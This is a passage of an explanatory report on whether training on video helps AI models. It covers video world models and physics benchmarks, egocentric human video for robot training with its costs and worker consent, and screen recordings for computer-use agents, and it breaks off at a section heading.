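In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, adding silent video hardly changed how well a model predicted text. Video has improved models' understanding of movement much more, and it has helped them plan robot actions and solve some visual puzzles. Most of this learning needs no labels, because the model is given part of a clip and either generates the missing frames or predicts an abstract description of them.

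### Generating the missing frames

Video generators usually work on compressed video. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a typical design in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* to test whether such models learn physics. A ready-made compression network turns each clip into a smaller grid of numbers. Given the clip's opening frames as context, the model learns to generate this grid from random noise by diffusion, as image models do. The compression network then turns the generated grid back into pixels.

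This design generates all the frames of a clip together, whereas Tong and colleagues' model generates them in order, and each frame can depend only on earlier ones. An interactive world model also has to generate frames in order, because later frames depend on actions the user hasn't taken yet.

A video generator needs some representation of a ball's speed to continue a clip of the ball rolling. But its training also rewards it for accurately predicting every blade of grass behind the ball, and Yann LeCun objects to the method for this reason.

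### Predicting a description instead

LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts a description that the model itself learns to produce. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta that included LeCun, trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Training works as follows:

1. Software cuts a clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and removes some of them.
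2. An encoder network, E, turns the remaining blocks, x, into lists of numbers.
3. A smaller network, P, receives these lists along with markers, Δ, for the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the lists that belong there.
4. A second encoder, Ē, processes the complete clip, y, and supplies the target lists.
5. Training adjusts E and P to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The loss is ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences over only the missing blocks. It would be zero if both encoders gave every clip the same list, but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, training sets Ē's parameters to a running average of E's rather than adjusting them directly, so the targets change slowly.

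Since the model helps set its own targets, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained small classifiers on its output to find out what it had learned. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions from movement, V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, while three leading image encoders scored 50% to 55%. On ImageNet, which tests recognition of objects in still pictures, all three did slightly better than V-JEPA 2. One would expect these results if video teaches movement that still images don't show, although V-JEPA 2 had also trained on clips from the Something-Something collection.

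V-JEPA 2 was also good at anticipating actions. Given first-person video of someone cooking, it had to name the action that would start one second later. The correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters to V-JEPA 2's 1 billion, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

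### Planning with 62 hours of robot video

To use the model for planning, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with readings of the gripper's position. The predictor predicts the encoder's description of the next frame from its description of the current frame, the gripper's position and a proposed movement. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for task or success.

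The system plans movements to reach a goal shown in a picture. It tries many possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples new movements similar to them. After several rounds, the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

The researchers tested the system in two labs that didn't appear in its training data. The table shows success rates in the second lab over ten trials per task.

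| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, learned from over a million examples, while V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from 23,000. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, trained on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2. The researchers adapted both to the same kind of robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many candidate movements in each round.

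Predicting descriptions therefore worked better in this test than generating frames, and used much less video. But the researchers were comparing their own method with a model that, as far as they knew, nobody had used to control a robot before. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at only grasping one, which is hard to explain except by chance or differences in set-up.

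For the pick-and-place tasks, the system also needed pictures of the goal and of two intermediate steps, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The encoder had learned from ordinary online video, so some of that learning evidently carried over to robots. The comparison doesn't show how much, because the three systems differ in design as well as data.

### Visual tasks that Veo 3 was not trained for

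Video generators can also do some visual tasks without further training. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and judged the eight-second video it produced. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks in an informal survey and seven in measured tests.

Google's video model Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts, up from 14% for Veo 2, announced about five months earlier. When asked to pick out all the animals in a picture and line them up, Veo 3 showed the correct number of animals up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did no better than chance. Veo 3 scored 0.77 for tracing the edges of objects, compared with 0.90 for a specialist system. On visual analogies, it could change an object's colour or size correctly but did worse than chance when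 reflecting or rotating one.

Success within ten attempts overstates how useful the model is, because someone has to pick out the right answer. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, success rates differed by 40 to 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompts.

A language model rewrites prompts before Veo 3 receives them, so the language model may have solved some tasks itself. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with sudoku. For mazes and symmetry, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the answer from the image alone. But when they gave Gemini the mazes as text characters, it beat Veo 3 on the small ones and fell behind only on 9-by-9 mazes. So Veo 3's advantage was in working with pictures, and the study gives little reason to think it had learned to reason more generally.

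Newer models still make basic mistakes on such tasks. *VGI-Bench* (2026) includes a generated video in which someone tilts a laptop, but a cup on the laptop's lid doesn't move. In another, cars are supposed to stay on their own tracks but drive through walls. Models often produce something that looks like the goal without correctly showing the steps to reach it.

### General video helped navigation more than extra navigation data

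Tong and colleagues tested whether general video could replace specialised recordings. They gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and trained it to predict the resulting view. To plan a route, the system compared 120 sequences of movements and chose the one whose predicted final view looked most like the goal. The researchers then measured how far the route strayed from the correct one.

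One experiment started with a model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling the navigation data reduced the model's errors moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of general data instead reduced them more. Of the general data, silent video helped most, but captioned images and plain text also helped, so part of the benefit wasn't specific to video.

A second experiment fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance levelled off when that share reached about 1%, or 2 billion tokens. This is good evidence that general training can supply most of what a model needs for a simple physical task, with a small amount of specialised data to adapt the model to it.

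However, the comparison may overstate the benefit of general video. At 256 tokens per frame, 100 billion tokens is about 390 million frames, which is probably more than the robot datasets contain. If so, training only on navigation meant repeating the same recordings, and new navigation recordings might have helped more.

### Physical laws or familiar cases

A model can predict everyday scenes well without learning the laws behind them. Kang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with simulated balls that rolled, collided and fell. Their models generated the rest of each clip from its first three frames. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an error of 0.012 in the speed of a rolling ball, close to the 0.010 that their measuring method gave for perfect videos. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and more data or larger models didn't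 reliably reduce it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction partway. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar objects. The share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10% as the training data grew from 600,000 clips of 6 combinations to 6 million clips of 60. This is encouraging for training on online video, where most new scenes combine familiar things. But the number of clips and the number of combinations grew together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

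Copying may not explain the failures of larger generators. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three open models by requesting videos with particular physical values, such as a given strength of gravity, and calculating the actual values from the motion. In two of the models, when the motion was clear enough to measure, the value depended on the random seed (the number that sets the starting noise) and hardly at all on the request. Neither copying the nearest case nor always using one default value would produce this pattern. But the models were fairly old, and the test scenes were simple drawings unlike most of their training video.

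The strongest video models of late 2026 do better on physics but are far from reliable. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks with measurable outcomes. For example, an object dropped from rest should fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Scores run from 0 to 100 and mostly measure closeness to the correct result, with a small part based on visual consistency. The table shows the three best models.

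| Task | Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos 3 Super (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Average over all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

Models did well when the correct result was a stable arrangement and badly when they had to get a process right over time. Falling objects are common in online video, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the low free-fall scores. Animations that obeyed physical laws scored 97.5 on average, although they were easier to measure than realistic video. The measuring software therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low scores either.

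Other tests in 2026 found similar weaknesses. In June, *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.69 on questions about physics and 0.95 on whether the right objects appeared, while Veo 3 scored 0.68 and 0.98. In July, *Apple-π* (2026) found that models did worse when the governing physical law changed, and when the scenes were real instead of simulated. In October, *PVBench* (2026) found much lower scores for physics than for visual quality and again ranked Seedance 2.5 first.

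In November, *PhyRubric* (2026) scored Seedance 2.5 at 44.2%, Veo 3.1 at 36.2% and the best open model at 14.9%. It also found that earlier tests gave high physics scores to videos that never showed the requested event. Open models left out the event in 20% to 45% of their videos, while Seedance and Veo did so in fewer than 9%. Older comparisons may therefore have understated how far ahead the leading models are.

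Google DeepMind's Genie 4, one of the newest interactive world models, wasn't in the October or November tests. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) say in *Genie 4* that it generates worlds with sound in real time and has "advanced physics". In *Genie 4 is now available*, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced its release to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Independent measurements like those of Gao and colleagues would be a better guide to its physics than the company's description.

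### How the gains grow with scale

The study doesn't separate the effects of data, model size and design on the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3, so that improvement isn't a scaling curve. Smaller research models give clearer measurements. Assran and colleagues changed one thing at a time and measured how average accuracy on six image and video tests changed from a baseline of 84.2%.

| Change | Gain in average accuracy |
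|---|---|
| 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 point |
| 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 points |
| 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 points |
| Longer clips and higher resolution | 0.7 points |

Training on eleven times as many videos added only one point. In a separate comparison, selecting better clips from one large YouTube collection added 1.4 points, so careful selection may help more than a much larger collection.

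Tests with more room for improvement can show larger gains. On the cooking test, the model scored 32.7% with 300 million parameters, 36.5% with 600 million and 38.0% with 1 billion. Assran and colleagues call this trend linear, but the first 300 million added parameters raised the score by 3.8 points, and the next 400 million raised it by only 1.5.

Tong and colleagues measured how the optimal model size and amount of training data change with compute. The optimal amount of visual data grows as compute to the power 0.63, compared with 0.53 for text, according to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*. Under the 6ND rule, which treats training compute as proportional to model size times data, the optimal model size then grows as compute to the power 0.37 for vision and 0.47 for text. For each tenfold increase in model size, the optimal amount of data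 therefore grows about 50-fold for vision and 13-fold for text.

If this pattern holds for larger models, developers could keep lowering the visual loss by training on far more video than they do now. But the measurements cover only image prediction, and they don't show that physical understanding or language would improve at the same rate.

### Whether the gains reach beyond vision and physical tasks

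None of these studies shows that learning from video improved a model's mathematics, coding or reasoning about text. V-JEPA 2 answered questions about video well once connected to a language model, but that is still a visual skill. Veo 3's maze-solving comes closest to general reasoning, but the study didn't test whether a language model trained on the same video would reason better in words.

There is some evidence that language models can also help video generators. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable, such as when a running child starts to stumble. Without written guidance, video generators tended to continue the clips with a routine outcome. The researchers then gave the same opening footage to a language model that can process video, and it described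 what was about to go wrong. When the generators received that description as a prompt, their videos came closer to what had really happened.

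## Can recordings of people doing physical work train robots?

After training on ordinary online video, V-JEPA 2 needed only a small amount of robot video to plan a robot arm's movements. Egocentric video, filmed from a person's point of view with a head-mounted camera, is closer to what a robot has to do. In several studies, adding more of it improved robots' physical skills, though the robots still needed some data of their own. None of the studies tested whether the recordings also improved a model's language or reasoning.

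### Why robots have no equivalent of web text

Any passage of text can serve as training data because it already contains the next word the model has to predict. As Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), a robot's training example has to pair camera images with the correct next movement, usually a set of joint angles. People have written text for their own purposes for centuries, but almost nobody recorded joint angles until they wanted to train robots.

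*EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an Apple project, says that no internet-scale collection of data exists for dexterous manipulation, the skilled handling of objects. The web has plenty of videos of people cooking and repairing things, but they don't contain the commands that would make a robot do the same.

### Four sources of robot data

In teleoperation, a person steers a real robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements of the robot's joints. The data fits the robot exactly, but every hour of recording takes up a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful. Generalist, a company that trains models for robots, says delays and poor visibility make operators slower and less fluid than people working with their own hands.

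Hand-held grippers let people record training data without a robot. A person does the task with a gripper like the robot's, and sensors record the gripper's movements. These movements are easy to transfer to the robot because the grippers are similar, but the recordings contain no finger movements and cover only tasks that a gripper can do.

Egocentric video is the easiest kind of recording to collect, because people can wear a camera while doing their normal work. But it doesn't capture force or touch, and hands often hide the object they are holding.

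Developers can train robots in simulation instead of recording people at work. They can train thousands of simulated robots in parallel, according to the Nvidia article *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). The software tracks every position and force in the simulated scene, but a robot may fail in the real world if the simulated physics is wrong. Cables and cloth are harder to simulate than rigid objects, and Nvidia's latest tools are designed to model them better.

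The table compares the four sources. The prices are what buyers in China pay for an hour of data, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article for the business site Huxiu. The hours are the amount of data Nvidia used to pretrain GR00T 2, its newest robot model, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026).

| Source | Price per hour | Hours used for GR00T 2 | What it fails to record |
|---|---|---|---|
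| Teleoperation | 500–1,000 yuan | 23,500 | Often touch, and natural speed |
| Hand-held grippers | 100–300 yuan | 10,000 | Finger movements |
| Egocentric video | 100–300 yuan | 403,000 | Force, touch and robot commands |
| Simulation | Mostly computing and building scenes | | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |

An hour of egocentric video costs $14 to $43 and an hour of teleoperation $71 to $143, at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar. Teleoperation costs at most about ten times as much, but Nvidia used 17 times as much egocentric video as teleoperation data, so price is probably not the only reason for the imbalance. Collecting more teleoperation data also takes more robots, while egocentric video needs only cameras and people who are already working.

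### From a head camera to a robot's joints

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by Nvidia, describe one complete method for turning human video into robot training:

1. Software estimates from the video how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were, including the wrist.
2. It combines the two estimates to find the wrist's position and orientation in the room, W. The movement to learn is ΔWᵗ = (W⁰)⁻¹Wᵗ, which is how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of a short sequence. This removes the effect of the wearer's head movements.
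3. It searches for the joint angles that bring a robot hand with 22 movable joints closest to the person's hand, without bending any joint too far. Engineers call this retargeting.
4. In pretraining, a model receives an image and a written instruction and predicts the next sequence of wrist movements and joint angles. EgoScale used 20,854 hours of video for this stage and trained on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.
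5. The model then trains on matched data, in which people and a robot do similar tasks in front of the same arrangement of cameras. The people wear the same gloves and trackers that operators use to steer the robot. This data covered 344 tabletop tasks, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings.
6. Finally, the model trains on robot demonstrations of the particular task it has to do, usually 100 of them.

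The first step introduces errors because software has to estimate the positions of fingers hidden from view. To limit these errors, EgoScale included 829 hours from EgoDex, which Hoque and colleagues recorded with a headset that tracks every joint of the hand. When Zheng and colleagues left out the fingers and pretrained a model on wrist movements alone, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

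The matched data mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. In one test, the model had one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 matched human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time after both pretraining and matched training, while models that had skipped either stage failed. The matched data already included other folding tasks, so the model wasn't learning to fold from a single example. In a test of unscrewing water bottles, the model succeeded 55% of the time.

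Developers can also use video without estimating hand positions. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a collection of videos of skilled work, suggests training only the part of the model that processes images, or training a model to predict how a scene will change. GR00T 2 is a "world-action model", which predicts the next video frames and the robot's movements, so it can learn from human video that contains no robot commands. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, says such models similarly use human video to learn to predict the scene and robot data to learn movements that a robot can carry out.

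### Prediction error and completed tasks

A model can get better at predicting movements without getting better at finishing tasks, so it matters which one a scaling study measures. Two further studies tested human video directly. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Tsinghua University, kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, varied the robot data that came before the human video. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports results from the company's own recordings of people and machines handling objects.

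| Study | What increased | Range | Prediction error | Performance on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Fell by about 37% | Completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 on 5 real tasks |
| EgoStudy | Human video | About 18 to 1,850 hours | Fell by 10% to 20% for wrist position | Success rose by 5.5 to 5.8 points in simulation |
| GR00T 2 | Human video | 0 to 403,000 hours | | Progress rose from 50% to 70% on 72 real tasks |
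| GEN-0 | Recordings of handling objects | Up to 270,000 hours | Fell along a power law | Success rose on real robots |
| Physical Intelligence | Variety of robot data | | | Adding human data nearly doubled performance in the best case |

**EgoScale.** Zheng and colleagues trained models on five amounts of video and fitted this formula to the lowest error each one reached:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

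L is the average squared error in predicting people's wrist and hand movements in 2,000 recordings that the model hadn't seen. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that would make L negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. With D in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002.

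The fit is very close (R² = 0.998), but it uses only five points and includes no minimum error. The fitted error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, a very approximate figure because the constants are rounded, so the real curve must flatten before then. Zheng and colleagues report no diminishing returns, which is true only per doubling of the hours. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error by as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many extra hours.

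The results on real robots are more important. The five tasks included rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The rise in score from 0.30 to 0.71 is good evidence that human video helped, because it is large and these models were not given the matched training. But the score includes partial credit, so a robot that only picked up a pair of tongs would score 0.4 on the task of moving fruit.

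In **EgoStudy**, Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They filtered about 18,000 hours of human video down to about 1,850. They then trained a vision-language-action model, which predicts movements from images and an instruction, and a world-action model on between 1% and 100% of the filtered video, together with a fixed amount of robot data. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the first model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the second. With 240 trials for each result, either gain could be chance, though it is somewhat reassuring that both models improved.

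In EgoStudy, more video improved predictions of where the wrist would go, but not consistently of how it would turn or what the fingers would do. This seems to conflict with EgoScale, whose error measure included the hand. One possible reason is that EgoScale measured error on human recordings, while EgoStudy measured it on robot recordings. A model can keep getting better at predicting how human fingers move without learning much about how a robot's do. EgoScale also had eleven times as much video and trained on joint angles, while EgoStudy trained on fingertip positions and orientations.

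**GR00T 2.** Nvidia's comparison covers the widest range of hours of egocentric video, from none to all 403,000. When trained without human video, the model made 50% progress on the 72 tasks, presumably because of its robot and gripper data. The percentages again measure progress, so a rise to 70% doesn't mean the robot finished 70% of the tasks.

A separate test used 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without a demonstration, 71% with one per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes to record. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations, but the 40% average success rate is a better guide to the robot's reliability. This test also didn't vary the amount of human video, so it shows how little extra data the finished model needs, but not which part of its training was responsible.

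For GEN-0, Generalist fitted a power law, L(D) = (D꜀/D)^α, to the error in predicting the next movement after training on a particular set of tasks. D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D꜀ and α are fitted constants. The company uses the formula to predict performance with a billion sequences. It also found that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while one with 7 billion kept improving.

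Generalist also ran blind comparisons between models on real robots. More pretraining led to higher success rates when each model had 5.6 hours of data for the task. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist pretrained its next model, GEN-1, on over 500,000 hours of recordings from people with wearable devices, and none from robots. GEN-1 then reached 99% with only about one hour of robot data per task. The company compares this with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. These averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The gain from 19% to 64% is better evidence for the recordings, because it compares the same model with and without pretraining. The gain from 64% to 99% can't be credited to data alone, because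 GEN-1 also had new training methods, including reinforcement learning.

A later version can attempt a task without further training after watching a person do it once with hand-held grippers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. The demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds, which is too short to teach a robot how to grip, so the model mainly uses it to choose among the skills it already has.

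Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence found that human video began to help only after a model had trained on robot data from enough different scenes, tasks and types of robot. When the robot data was most varied, adding human data nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. This suggests that human video doesn't simply replace robot data. But GEN-1 shows that robot pretraining isn't always necessary, at least when the human data comes from people wearing devices designed to record it.

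Training on human video has a real effect on robots, but the size of that effect varies greatly between studies. Companies testing their own models reported most of the large gains. Yuan and colleagues' smaller study shows why prediction error alone can be misleading.

### Who is collecting the recordings

In November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000 hours of video from Human-1M, a collection of about a million hours built for its own use. The release includes head and hand tracking and written descriptions of the actions, according to O’Shei (2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The release has about five times as much video as EgoScale used, so outside researchers can now test the scaling curve over a wider range.

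JD, the Chinese online retailer, has the largest announced plan. In April 2026 it said it would collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people in warehouses, shops and homes, or about 17 hours per person if everyone took part. That would be 25 times as much human video as GR00T 2 used, but in tokens it would be no more than about a quarter of Qwen3's text.

Other companies pay members of the public to record themselves. The American robot maker Figure launched an app called Index in August 2026. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, says that by October the app had received 37.5 million clips and people in 112 countries had downloaded it over 1.26 million times. In China, Mifeng (觅蜂科技), which grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, says its equipment has produced over a million hours of recordings covering more than 500 kinds of task.

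Memories.ai, a start-up in San Francisco, says it collected over a million hours of recordings in the first month of testing its platform and is aiming for more than 10 million by March 2027. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company says three of the top five AI labs are customers, although it won't name them. So AI labs, as well as robot makers, are interested in these recordings. Customers want more varied workplaces and camera angles, including views from the wrist that show exactly when a hand touches an object.

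### What an hour costs

易 describes a Chinese garment factory that pays sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour, about $1.40, to wear a camera while they do their usual work. Mifeng's platform pays the public a basic 20 yuan for each hour of video it accepts. Bonuses can raise this to 45 yuan, the rate staff had advertised before the launch. People have to rent the camera, for 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise. At the basic rate, it takes almost two accepted hours a day to cover the normal rent.

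Rejected footage lowers earnings further. Yi spent half an hour wiping tables and doing similar chores for the platform, which accepted just over 20 minutes of footage and paid less than 10 yuan.

If the person recording receives 20 yuan and the finished hour of video sells for 100 to 300, the remaining 80 to 280 yuan has to cover equipment, recruitment, data transfer, cleaning, labelling and checking, as well as any profit. Reconstructing hand movements in three dimensions adds to the processing cost. Companies also lose money on video that passes their own checks but that the customer later rejects.

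At these prices, 10 million hours would cost 1 to 3 billion yuan, or roughly $140 million to $430 million. Usable data could cost much more. Yuan and colleagues kept only about a tenth of their raw video, and a buyer who had to discard as much would pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per usable hour, more than the quoted price of teleoperation. This comparison is pessimistic because sellers have usually screened their footage already, and some teleoperation data is unusable too.

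### What workers agree to

The sewing workers knew about the cameras and the extra pay. But according to 易, many didn't think much about where the recordings would go or what buyers would use them for. Orders can also pass through several subcontractors before reaching the people recording, which makes it harder for them to find out who will have the video.

Accepting a camera for extra pay is weak consent if the worker doesn't know that the video will train robots, possibly to do the same job. It can also be hard to refuse when an employer asks and nearly everyone else in the factory has agreed. People who sign up for Index or Memories.ai have a clearer choice, because both companies ask for recordings specifically to train robots. However, Shao points out that the cameras may also capture co-workers and passers-by, who haven't signed up.

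### What the recordings leave out

A sewing worker can feel when two layers of cloth slip and immediately adjust the pressure of her fingers. A head camera records the adjustment but not the feeling that prompted it. A robot trained on thousands of hours of sewing video may therefore still be unable to sew a garment. Hand tracking, which Human-1M includes, doesn't solve this problem. O'Shei notes that video of human hands lacks data on touch and on the forces at a robot's joints.

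Human hands also differ from robot hands. During contact, a small error in position can change which part of a finger touches an object, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason finger predictions didn't improve. Some transfer is still possible. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on movements for a 22-joint hand, then adapted it to a Unitree G1 robot with three-fingered hands. Success on two tasks was over 30 percentage points higher than without human pretraining, but they had also added some recordings from that robot.

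More hours of the same routine add little. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating one video 100,000 times might produce 100,000 hours but hardly any new information. Generalist found that quality and variety mattered more than volume. In Yuan and colleagues' study, models whose only human video came from EgoDex had wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount of mixed video, though the researchers say that differences in the robot data also contributed to the gap. Still, video from a factory where hundreds of people sew the same seam is probably much less useful than you would expect from its total hours.

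### Robots run by general models

General-purpose models have also started to control robots, which raises the question of how many specialised recordings they need. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks on another simulated test, RoboLab-120, and beat several specialised robot models, 易 reports. But Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, compared with about 0.12 seconds for the fast version of GR00T 2.

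These results suggest that planning and movement can come from different models. In a toy-assembly test, GR00T 2 working alone succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts at each toy, and in 97 or 98 when a general reasoning model checked its progress and dealt with mistakes. None of these results shows that human video is unnecessary, because some of the leading AI labs are apparently buying it, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their full training data.

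## Can recordings of people working at computers extend gains in office work?

Recordings of computer work avoid a major difficulty with recordings of physical work, which is that a robot's hand differs from a person's. An AI agent that operates software can use the same keyboard and mouse commands as an office worker. A computer can also log each keystroke exactly, while a head camera can't measure how hard someone grips a cup.

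The web already has plenty of finished reports and spreadsheets to train on. But a finished budget doesn't show which files the accountant opened, which formula gave a wrong total or what she checked that total against. A recording of her screen, keystrokes and mouse movements contains those steps, and training on such recordings might teach an agent how to do the work.

### How inverse dynamics labels a video

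Most screen recordings online are plain video, with no log of what the person pressed. Inverse dynamics means working out the action from the change it caused. If a "k" appears in a document, for example, someone probably pressed the K key. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, used this method to teach a model to play the video game Minecraft:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their screens, keypresses and mouse movements, for 1,962 hours in the largest version.
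2. An inverse dynamics model learned to predict the action at each moment from the frames before and after it, p(aₜ | o₁…oₙ), where aₜ is the action at time t and o₁ to oₙ are all the frames of a clip. On recordings it hadn't seen, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.
3. The researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered it down to about 70,000 suitable hours.
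4. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of this video with actions.
5. A new model with 500 million parameters learned to predict the player's next action from past and present frames only, π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ), because an agent can't see the future.

Labelling is much easier than playing, since the later frames usually reveal what the player did. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model, which does the labelling, needed about a hundredth as much data as a model that learned to play from the same recordings. In a separate test, training the labelling model on more than about 100 hours of contractor play didn't improve the results further. Those 100 hours would cost around $2,000, while paying contractors to record 70,000 hours would have cost millions.

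The trained model played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It was mainly useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning. After some extra training on videos of the early game and then reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. People with the same goal made one in 12%. A model that began reinforcement learning from scratch earned almost no reward.

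More video helped. After further training on contractors' recordings, only models trained on more than 5,000 hours of video made crafting tables, and only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. But that model was seven times larger than the others in this comparison, so the additional video may not fully explain its better results.

### From Minecraft to office software

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, applied the method to YouTube tutorials for programs such as Excel. One network detected when each action happened, and another inferred details such as where a click landed. Together they extracted 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens, from 39,000 videos. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these steps, then on 8 billion tokens of demonstrations that people had recorded and annotated.

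The labels were much less accurate than in Minecraft. The first network detected 70% of actions in a test set, and the second identified the details correctly for 66% of a sample of 500. If the two kinds of error are independent, fewer than half the actions in the videos ended up in the training data with correct labels. Single keypresses were the hardest to detect because many leave little trace on the screen, and the first network detected only 8% of them.

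Training an inverse dynamics model needn't involve contractors. *Watch and Learn* (2025) used more than 600,000 web interactions that software had labelled automatically.

Lu and colleagues tested their model on two benchmarks. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop and counts only completed tasks. AgentNetBench checks individual steps against human-approved actions for 100 recorded tasks. The table shows how the scores changed with the amount of tutorial video.

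| Share of tutorial data used | OSWorld-Verified (tasks completed) | AgentNetBench (correct steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| Half | 13.3% | 68.1% |
| All | 15.7% | 69.3% |

The overall gain on OSWorld-Verified is about 24 more completed tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. The first half of the data added 4 points on each test, but the second half added only 2.4 points on OSWorld-Verified and 1.2 on the other test. The 2.4-point gain is about nine tasks and could easily be noise. So the results show that the recordings help, but three data points are too few to estimate how much ten times as many recordings would add.

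Some of the gain could also come from imitating GPT-5 rather than from the tutorials. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a short reason for each action, and they trained their model on those reasons as well.

### Learning from recordings without instructions

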